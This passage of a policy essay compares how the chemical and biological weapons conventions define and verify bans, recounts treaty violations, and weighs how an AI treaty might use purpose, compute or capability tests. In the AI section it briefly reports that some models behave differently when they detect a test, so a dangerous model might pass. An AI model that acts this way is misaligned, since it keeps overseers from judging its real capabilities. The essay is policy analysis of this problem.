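The CWC thus reverses the 1933 British draft's default for chemicals with both peaceful and hostile uses. The draft let a state keep chlorine unless the state had a hostile intention, whereas the CWC counts chlorine as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose. The CWC treats every toxic chemical the way the draft treated only substances like mustard gas. It also never defines a hostile purpose, so a government that finds a new way to use poison against people cannot argue that the treaty omits it.

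A holder must have a permitted purpose and keep only a quantity consistent with it. An army may keep a little nerve agent to test its gas masks, but ten tonnes would be far too much for that purpose. The League's experts had noted that even outdoor tests of protective equipment need very little gas compared with an attack. Because of this difference, other states can use the size of a stockpile as evidence of its purpose, which partly answers the experts' objection that nobody can see a government's intentions.

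Quantity is only a partial test, because industry uses some chemicals in bulk. A waterworks or a plastics factory may legitimately hold enough chlorine or phosgene for a serious attack. Whether such a stock counts as a weapon then depends on its purpose.

Zanders suggests that the same default would help with nuclear technology. He argues that if all uranium enrichment were forbidden except for permitted purposes, governments would no longer need to haggle over how many centrifuges a country may have. That seems optimistic, because under a rule on "types and quantities" they would still have to argue about how many centrifuges a country's reactors justified.

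### What the schedules add

Nobody could inspect every place that keeps a toxic chemical, so the CWC has an annex with three lists, called schedules, that determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. Under Article II, the schedules exist "for the application of verification measures". They do not limit the ban, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone holds it for a forbidden purpose.

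Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. The OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the first criterion for this schedule as whether the chemical has been developed, produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon. Schedule 2 covers other chemicals that pose a significant risk, including important precursors. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in large amounts. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, medicines and pesticides, is on Schedule 3.

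The more ordinary uses a chemical has, the more of it a site can handle before anyone must declare it. The thresholds for inspection are generally ten times those for declaring a chemical, according to *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the CWC (NACWC).

| Chemicals | A site must be declared above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year, for research or medical work | Any declared site |
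| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Most organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for permitted purposes. The last row of the table covers factories whose products are not on any list. The UK government (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because their equipment is versatile. A factory that makes a harmless product might later be able to make something else.

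The schedules also determine what members may trade with countries outside the treaty. In UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (2002), Alexander Kelle, a researcher on chemical disarmament, describes three levels of restriction. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with these countries. They could trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them for only three years after the treaty took effect. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the buyer's government must certify who will use them and for what.

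Inspections of Schedule 3 factories are fairly light. Under the CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW picks sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site. It gives at least five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Each country's annual limit, counting both Schedule 3 sites and the factories in the last row of the table, is three visits plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight visits a year, so the average site would wait more than 12 years between visits. With 400 sites, the average wait would be at least 20 years.

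### The same phosgene in a factory and an army depot

Suppose a company makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year at one site and turns all of it into plastics. Its purpose is permitted, and the quantity fits its business. Its government must tell the OPCW who owns the site, where it is, what the plant mainly does and why it makes phosgene. The government must also report the output, but only as a range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors may visit the site because it makes more than 200 tonnes a year.

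If the company made 150 tonnes, its government would still declare the site, but the site would not face routine inspections. If it made 20 tonnes, the government would not declare the site. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies, confirms that a site making less than 30 tonnes has nothing to submit.

Suppose the army buys 20 tonnes of the company's phosgene to fill shells. Those 20 tonnes are chemical weapons, although they are chemically identical to the other 480 and fall below every threshold for Schedule 3. If the army already has them when its country joins the CWC, the government must declare them and then destroy them. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* gives the deadline for declaring chemical weapons as 30 days after joining. If the army acquires the phosgene after the country joins, the country has broken the treaty, and declaring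 the weapons would not make them lawful. Any empty shells specifically designed for the gas are chemical weapons too.

The rules for factories also depend on purpose. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare every site that has made any amount of a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1946.

The army could lawfully hold a few kilograms of phosgene to test its masks without declaring it as a weapon, although each member is supposed to report on its national protection programme. In 2002 Kelle found that only a minority had done so.

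| Holder and purpose | Amount | Lawful? | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, for plastics | 500 tonnes made a year | Yes | Site, purpose and range of output; open to routine inspection |
| Company, for plastics | 150 tonnes made a year | Yes | Site, purpose and range of output |
| Company, for plastics | 20 tonnes made a year | Yes | None for the site |
| Army, to test masks | A few kilograms | Yes | None for the phosgene itself |
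| Army, to fill shells | 20 tonnes | No | All of it on joining, followed by destruction |

The example also shows how hard it would be to catch the army. The company declares only a range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so its declaration would be the same whether it sent 500 tonnes to plastics factories or 480. Inspectors check that the site's activities match its declaration, and look especially for Schedule 1 chemicals. They can see the company's records only if the inspected country agrees. Without a tip from an informant or a foreign intelligence service, they would probably miss 20 tonnes of phosgene leaving by lorry. The criterion makes the army's stock illegal, but routine checks are better at finding nerve agent factories than at tracking an ordinary chemical to a secret depot.

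### Tear gas and the police

Tear gas is the clearest case of a chemical whose legal status depends on who uses it. Police may fire it at rioters, but an army may not fire it at enemy troops. The CWC defines a riot control agent as a chemical, not listed in the treaty's schedules, that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends.

The 1932 committee had reached much the same compromise. It accepted that police might prefer tear gas to bullets, but refused to allow it in war because soldiers and investigators would struggle to tell one gas from another. It also worried that a government might build up a military stock and call it police equipment. The British draft therefore required states to report which tear gases their police intended to use and the number of devices for releasing them, so that a commission could notice if a state had too much.

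The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much of each. The rule on types and quantities still applies, so a country with a small police force and enough tear gas for a military campaign would be in breach, though its declaration would not reveal this.

Article II also does not define "law enforcement" or "method of warfare". The two are easy to tell apart when police face a crowd in their own capital, but much harder when soldiers occupying a foreign town face a riot or want to drive armed men out of a building full of civilians.

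### Drugs that incapacitate

Some drugs act on the brain and can make people unconscious. The OPCW's definitions page notes that the CWC does not name these drugs, but they count as toxic chemicals because they cause temporary incapacitation. Hospitals can use them as anaesthetics. Police use is disputed because the treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement is broader than riot control, and some governments could read this as allowing police to use chemicals stronger than tear gas.

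In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. The drug killed more than 120 of them. Weapons described as "non-lethal" were already being debated before the CWC's first review conference in 2003.

The episode exposed a weakness in classifying chemicals by purpose. Russia could say that rescuing hostages was law enforcement, while critics could reply that a government preparing drugs and sprayers for its police would also be developing much of what an army would need. In December 2021 the CWC's members decided by vote, with Russia opposed, that spraying such drugs into the air was inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. The decision narrowed the exception but left the treaty's text unchanged, so a government that rejects the decision can still interpret the text its own way.

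### Defensive research on germs

The BWC's exception for protective purposes causes the most trouble, because defensive research can look much like weapons research. Scientists need the microbe that causes a disease to test a vaccine against it, and they may have to create a new strain to learn how dangerous it might be. The League's experts had already pointed out in 1932 that every bacteriological laboratory kept dangerous microbes, and concluded that it was impossible in practice to prevent preparations for germ warfare.

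Quantity is also less useful for judging biological agents than chemicals, because microbes multiply. A state that wanted a weapon could keep a small, justifiable sample and grow more when it needed to.

In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding defend the BWC's definition, arguing that it covers gene editing, automated laboratories and pathogens designed with AI, although nobody in 1972 had any of these in mind. But they acknowledge that hostile intent is hard to prove and that states can disagree about what the definition covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop-eating insect from an aircraft. In the dispute that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the BWC did not apply to insects. In 2022 Russia alleged at the UN Security Council that the United States was backing a weapons programme in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim and accused Russia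 of spreading disinformation.

Bijl and colleagues propose that inspectors score laboratories on technical risk, management, negligence and openness instead of trying to prove intent. A laboratory with unexplained stocks, hidden protocols or no safety planning would score poorly, and the worst scores could lead to an investigation. This would give inspectors something to observe, and governments might find a poor score easier to accept than an accusation of making weapons. But the scores would reflect how well a laboratory is run as much as what it is for. A hospital laboratory in a poor country might score badly because it lacked money, as Bijl and colleagues recognise, and a disciplined weapons programme might score well if its paperwork was good.

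### Nerve agents missing from the schedules

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks, none of which were on the CWC's schedules when one was used to poison people in Salisbury in 2018. They were still unlawful, because they were toxic chemicals and murder is not a permitted purpose. If the treaty had banned only named chemicals, the poisoners' government could have argued that it had never promised to give up this one.

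But the gap did weaken verification. The one-tonne national limit and the duty to declare small laboratories apply only to chemicals on Schedule 1, and the ban on sales to countries outside the treaty covers only Schedules 1 and 2. A laboratory could make an unlisted nerve agent for supposedly protective research without triggering any of these rules. Novichoks met the first criterion for Schedule 1 long before 2018, because the Soviet Union had developed them as weapons. Members did not agree to add them until November 2019, in the first changes to the schedules since the treaty was written. The additions took effect in June 2020.

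## Whether an AI prohibition can be defined by purpose

The CWC defines chemical weapons by purpose, so it covered Novichoks before anyone had listed them. Governments writing a treaty on AI would want the same advantage, since a list of forbidden models would soon be out of date. The BWC also defines weapons by purpose, and it already applies to some possible uses of AI.

### How far the BWC reaches

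Article I applies however an agent was made, so it covers a virus designed with an AI model. Bijl and colleagues extend this reasoning to weapons that beginners make with help from a language model, because the danger still comes from a biological agent.

The legal status of the AI model itself is less clear, because a model is neither an agent nor a toxin, and the BWC's clause on equipment covers only equipment designed to use them, such as a sprayer. A state that trained a model to design a more contagious plague would probably still breach Article I, because it would be developing a weapon. If it gave the model to another state for the same purpose, it would probably also breach Article III's ban on assistance. But in both cases the breach would be the weapons work, and the model would mainly be evidence of it. A company that published an equally capable model to help vaccine researchers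 would not be doing anything the BWC forbids.

The parties have not settled the matter in their joint statements. They last reviewed the treaty article by article in 2016, when they reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. That wording is broad enough to include AI, but the parties did not specify when a model would itself be unlawful. The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 produced no such review but set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. SIPRI reports that the group began drafting concrete text in 2025, but that procedural deadlock stopped it from adopting a substantive final report that year.

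NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some progress in August 2026 toward a body that would report on new science and technology. Delegations still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers, and had five days of negotiations left before the group's report to the next review conference in 2027. The proposed body could advise governments on what AI makes possible, but its advice would not make any model illegal.

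The United States has recently presented AI more as a way to enforce the BWC than as something the treaty should restrict. President Trump said in his September 2025 UN speech that his administration would use AI to help uphold the ban, and NTI welcomed the plan. American diplomats then invited other countries to join an AI verification initiative. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the treaty must also cover the risks AI creates.

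Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, describes calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". If governments wanted to restrict the models themselves, they would have to specify which ones, whether they amended the BWC or wrote a new treaty.

### A trial clause and three models

The clause below puts AI models in the place of biological agents and otherwise stays close to Article I of the BWC:

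> Each party undertakes never to develop, acquire or keep (1) AI models, however trained, of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective, scientific, commercial or other peaceful purposes, or (2) software designed to use such models for hostile purposes.

A public health institute might train a model on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and use it to choose targets for vaccines. The clause permits this. If an army took a copy to design a virus that existing vaccines could not stop, its copy would be unlawful, although the two files would be identical. A definition based on purpose works about as well for models as it does for microbes, and it has the same weakness. To prepare a better vaccine, the institute may need to ask the model which mutations would defeat the current one, and a weapons designer would ask the same thing.

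Suppose a military unit trains a model to shut down a neighbouring country's power grid. The clause forbids this work from the start, even if the unit never launches an attack. The unit could claim that it only wanted to test its own country's defences. Outsiders would need access to its training records to help them judge that claim. Evidence that the model practised against equipment only the neighbour uses would count against the claim, because such practice has little protective value.

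The clause fails with a general-purpose model. Suppose a company trains a model to write and correct software, and its testers then discover that it can also break into well-defended networks. Nobody intended this, but finding mistakes in code helps with both repair and attack. The company trained the model for a peaceful purpose and still has one for keeping it, since programmers use it every day and banks pay to test their own systems with it. The company therefore complies with the clause throughout, yet a thief who copied the weights might have as good a weapon as the military unit.

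A prohibition defined by purpose may not cover a dangerous general-purpose AI model, because the model can become dangerous as a by-product of ordinary commercial work, without any hostile purpose. Biological weapons seldom raise this difficulty. Someone who wants to use anthrax as a weapon has to choose a strain, grow a lot of it and turn it into particles that float in the air. Each step is deliberate, and together they reveal the purpose.

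The company does not acquire a hostile purpose by learning what the model can do, although one could argue that its position changes because it then knowingly keeps a dangerous thing. Hospitals know that anaesthetics can kill, and the CWC lets them keep anaesthetics. The drafters could instead ban the hacking capability itself, whatever the company wanted it for. This capability ban would cover the general model, but it would also take a useful tool away from the banks.

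### What could replace quantity

Under the BWC and CWC, the size of a stock can be evidence of its purpose, but the number of copies of an AI model is almost no evidence of the model's purpose, because anyone who has one copy can make more. An AI treaty would need another measurement that could show whether a model exceeds what its stated purpose requires. The main candidates are the model's training data, the computing power used to train it, and its performance in tests.

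Training data can show what a model is for. A collection of virus sequences would make sense at a vaccine institute but look odd at a company that makes spreadsheets. A commenter on Katalina Hernández's LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025) went further and proposed forbidding every system unless it was verifiably incapable of being dangerous. A system might qualify, for instance, because it had been trained only on something narrow, such as protein structures. The CWC has a similar default for toxic chemicals. But several of the deadliest toxins are proteins, so a model trained only on protein structures could be dangerous too. A test based on training data would also miss the company's general model, which learned to hack from ordinary code.

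Training compute is the closest equivalent to a quantity, because it is a number that inspectors could in principle check. They could infer little about purpose from it, since a model for medical research may take as much computation as one for attack. Scher and colleagues propose a limit on training compute but acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Such a limit would also miss small specialised models and cheap additions to existing ones. A reader of Hernández's post recalls that about four months after OpenAI announced a model with much better reasoning in mathematics and programming, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

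Tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts discussed how governments might set limits on AI. For AI that manipulates people, one suggestion was to compare what people can do alone, what they can do with a model's help, and what the model can do by itself. A treaty could use the same comparison for hacking or pathogen design.

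The participants also saw problems with limits based on capability. AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and because this happens gradually, any line would be somewhat arbitrary. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a dangerous one might pass. Testing also requires at least a partly trained model, which is late for anyone who thinks the first failure could leave no chance to recover. A high score on a hacking test does not show whether the model's owner wants to attack a bank or protect it.

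The table applies each measure, used alone as a ban, to the three models.

| Basis of the ban | Vaccine model | General model that learned to hack | Model built for attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lawful | Lawful | Forbidden |
| Dangerous training data | Forbidden | Lawful | Forbidden if it trained on attack tools |
| Training compute | Lawful if small | Forbidden if large enough | Lawful if small |
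| Tested capability | Forbidden if it can design pathogens | Forbidden if the test finds the skill | Forbidden if the test finds the skill |

Any measure, such as a hacking test, that could be used to ban a general-purpose model could also ban something valuable. It may be better to use these measures as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its schedules of chemicals, to decide who must report and admit inspectors. A company whose model did well in a hacking test would then have to explain why it kept the model, who could use it and how it protected the weights. Governments would at least learn that the model existed. They would still need a separate rule on what the owner may do with it, because a ban defined by purpose would not cover a model built for general use.

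### A presumption instead of proof

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely confirm that a system met this definition, and a developer could always deny having aimed to build one that did. The draft therefore limits training compute and adds that any development which breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

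This removes the need to prove intent, a problem the League of Nations' experts could not solve in 1932. Inspectors would need to establish only how much computation a developer had used and whether it had permission. The draft sets out no way for a developer to rebut the assumption, although it would give an accused state five days to clarify its conduct.

The draft lets parties use force, as a last resort, against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. Under the presumption, a company that secretly exceeded the limit to build a better medical model would still count as having that aim, and its data centre could become a lawful target. Any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, which ought to protect the company in most cases.

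The draft's exceptions do take purpose into account. The treaty's executive council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow larger training runs for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Unlike a chemical company under the CWC, an AI company with a peaceful purpose would need permission first. Medium-sized training runs would also need approval, though it would normally be assumed if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could halt a run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could test finished models to decide whether the limits needed changing.

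The draft would treat the three models differently than the trial clause would. The vaccine institute could train a small model without telling anyone, but would need an exception for a very large one. The agency might notice the general model's hacking skill during training and stop the run even though nobody had a hostile purpose, which is an advantage over the BWC's approach. But the military unit could lawfully build its attack model if the model stayed below the lowest limit, because the draft is about superintelligence, not cyberattacks. A government worried about both would need the draft's limits and a clause on purpose.

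### The objection to defining a ban by its outcome

Hernández, who has worked as a corporate lawyer at technology companies, objects to proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that a court could be sure of the offence only after the extinction, when no courts would exist. She wants the law to forbid earlier and more specific things, such as an AI system's demonstrated ability to copy itself or to acquire resources without human help. She also wants strict liability, under which a company is responsible even if it intended no harm and took care to avoid it.

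Her objection applies better to slogans than to the draft treaty. The draft's definition concerns what a system could do, so it can be applied before a catastrophe, and inspectors can check the limits on compute beforehand. When a reader pointed out that most proposals she might have in mind already used limits on compute or chips, Hernández conceded that her claim was "probably too broad". She had been thinking of how campaigners talk, and had not yet read the book. She still expects companies to exploit any limit on compute, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law.

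She cites nuclear arms control as a model for precise rules, with its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These figures are less helpful as a model than they look. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium amounts to plan their checks, and the amounts do not limit what a state may own. The missile figures come from the export rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime. They are closer to the CWC's schedules than to its definition of a weapon.

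Other readers doubted that precision was the right goal. One wanted to start with an obviously overbroad ban and then narrow it as knowledge improved, because waiting for an exact definition would use up the time left to act. Another cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features in detail. In this reader's view, it mostly outlawed guns that looked military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. This reader proposed that the United States and China issue a long list of forbidden activities and also forbid any new route to superintelligence.

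A lawyer in Tokyo suggested that a vague rule can work if the authority enforcing it is strict. The lawyer wrote that Japan's tax agency publishes guidance for companies but does not consider itself bound by it when a company exploits a gap in bad faith. Hernández replied that AI companies might move their most dangerous work to countries with weaker rules. An international agency would also find it harder to act as the Japanese agency does, because the powerful states that fund it would be among the states it judged.

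The CWC combines a broad definition with precise schedules, which suggests that drafters can use both. Hernández's strict liability could make a company liable for a general model that learned to hack by accident, which neither the CWC's definition nor the trial clause would do. But a company that was liable for whatever its tests revealed would have a reason not to test hard. Somebody else would have to run the tests, and would need access to the model before its release.

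## How well the development and possession bans have held

States have broken both conventions. The Soviet Union committed the worst violation of the BWC, starting soon after it signed and continuing for about twenty years. Members of the CWC have destroyed every chemical stockpile they declared on joining, but Syria hid part of its arsenal and kept using gas.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

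The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons.

Much of the evidence comes from people who left the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later estimated that more than 60,000 people worked in the programme at its height in the late 1980s, about half of them for Biopreparat. The defence ministry ran its own laboratories and factories, the agriculture ministry worked on crop and livestock diseases, and health ministry institutes studied plague. Alibek's total is one insider's estimate, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed other veterans for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012),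 also describe a workforce of tens of thousands.

The programme was built for a large war. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States complained to Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied that there was an offensive programme. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia also agreed to further visits, but these ended within a few years, and foreign experts never entered the main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia and North Korea both have offensive programmes. Both countries deny it, and the published reports give little evidence.

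### How Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the BWC gave it no right to send inspectors.

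The two accounts implied different illnesses, because eating infected meat usually causes anthrax in the gut, while breathing in spores causes it in the chest. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies. These showed severe bleeding around the lymph nodes of the chest, which pointed to inhalation.

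Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Nixon's officials, had found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 and 1993 he took a team to the city. The team used an official list of the dead, gravestones and interviews with families to work out where the victims had spent their days in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

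In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues concluded that spores from the military site had killed at least 66 people. Bad meat could not easily explain why the cases were downwind of the site. The team also calculated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

A leak alone does not prove that a laboratory was making weapons, since vaccine researchers keep anthrax too. Outsiders had to rely on Yeltsin's admission and the accounts of former staff to establish that. The study also shows that investigators can establish the source of an outbreak without help from the laboratory's owner if they can visit the area, which in this case they could not do until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

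### Iraq's programme

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, after losing the Gulf War. It did most of its work on biological weapons before the treaty fully bound it, although a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose even before ratifying it. By its own later account, Iraq made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

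The UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq than any disarmament treaty allows. They could go almost anywhere and demand almost any document, yet Iraq denied for four years that it had an offensive programme. The inspectors' best clue was that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that. In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents. The following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, it admitted putting them into weapons.

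The inspectors demolished the main factory in 1996. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the weapons in 1991 but could not prove it. American and British leaders cited the missing stocks when they invaded in 2003, but search teams found none. The inspectors had uncovered Iraq's germ programme but could not convince suspicious governments that it was gone.

### The 2001 protocol and the talks since

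BWC members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Six weeks later, the New York Times reported an awkward example of that research, in which American scientists had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to study it.

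The American objection was partly sound, because the draft protocol offered much weaker powers than the inspectors in Iraq had, and even those inspectors had struggled. But the protocol might have made cheating harder, and its rejection left the BWC with nothing comparable.

The working group set up in 2022 reopened the question of verification. It did not finish in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and met twice more in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of August. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026.

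The talks may be further from success than that figure suggests. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and a delegation can withdraw it if the whole report fails. The group also works by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Even adopting the full report would not start inspections, because its text on verification covers what members should discuss next. The firmer proposals are for two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology.

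Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Work under the Protocol would focus on investigating alleged use. Governments unable to verify a ban on possession would then rely on the older ban on use instead.

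In September 2025, President Trump announced a plan to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with AI. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the plan as an apparent reversal of more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but finds little substance in his remarks, which lasted under two minutes.

AI might well help with part of verification. A system that compared trade records with the needs of a country's hospitals could have flagged Iraq's imports of growth medium. But governments would have to report their data honestly, and inspectors would still have to visit suspicious laboratories. The American delegation has not clearly endorsed such visits. When delegates discussed verification in August 2026, it raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding".

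### The destruction of declared chemical weapons

The CWC's best result is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia had the largest stock, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished in September 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and finished on 7 July 2023, when it destroyed its last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky.

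Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, which included every permitted extension. Nobody seriously suspected the United States of wanting to keep its old weapons. Its delay came mainly from the cost of destroying them safely and from opposition by people who lived near the sites.

Japan has a separate obligation to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War, and it has not finished. Chinese officials say Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

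### What Syria kept

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. The OPCW's experts soon found gaps in the declaration and never managed to confirm it. In April 2017 Syrian government forces killed civilians with sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and a year later chlorine killed people in Douma. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war by early 2019 and attributed nearly all of them to the government. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could buy for its waterworks.

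OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The hidden weapons were discovered only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. By May 2026, Syrian teams working with the OPCW had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs and ingredients for sarin, The National (2026) reported. Some of the bombs matched those dropped on Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The finds also included rockets of the type that killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta in August 2013, shortly before Syria joined the treaty.

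Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The newspaper's Arabic edition, reporting on the director-general's speech, added that the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and that in early November its team identified more equipment that had probably served the weapons programme. In an interview cited in Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubted that his country would ever be able to make a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes hit the stores after Assad fell.

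Libya followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It joined in 2004 and declared its mustard gas. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities found and declared more.

### Poisonings and tear gas

Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after handling a discarded bottle of the agent. Britain blames Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but had no mandate to say who had used it.

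Britain also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok in 2020. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed him in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in some South American frogs, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies all three attacks. If Britain is right about how Navalny died, Russia broke both conventions by killing him, because the BWC also covers toxins.

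The best-documented violations in Ukraine involve CS, a common tear gas. The OPCW (2024) reported in November that two independent laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front. In February, the OPCW (2025) reported CS or related compounds in every grenade collected from an observation post and a resting position. According to The Sun (2025), a third OPCW report in June 2025 added the remains of a drone to the contaminated items.

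The three reports did not name a culprit because Ukraine had asked for technical help with samples. The OPCW's staff said their task was to establish whether the grenades came from the front line and "never to look at where the grenades came from" (*OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, Arms Control Today).

Ukraine carried out its own investigation of a September 2024 tear-gas attack, with OPCW assistance, and in November 2026 it blamed Russian forces. Investigators linked the samples to a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they said showed a drone dropping the grenade (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW said Ukraine's handling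 of the evidence met its standards, which supports the laboratory results more than it supports the video.

Ukraine alleges more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022. Nobody has independently verified that total, but the use of CS on the battlefield is well established. Western intelligence agencies say that Russian troops use it to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War, but the OPCW did not identify it in any of its three reports. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

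The CWC lets states keep tear gas for their police, so the attacks in Ukraine broke the treaty's separate rule against using it in war. In Syria, too, most attacks used a chemical that is legally sold for civilian purposes. The CWC has therefore worked worst where it lets people own a chemical and bans only its misuse. Supporters of development bans would expect this, but governments may also break a rule on tear gas more readily than one on nerve agents because the harm seems smaller.

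### Three measures of success

Destroying stockpiles, ending programmes and preventing use are separate results, and a treaty can do well on one and badly on another. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Measure | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
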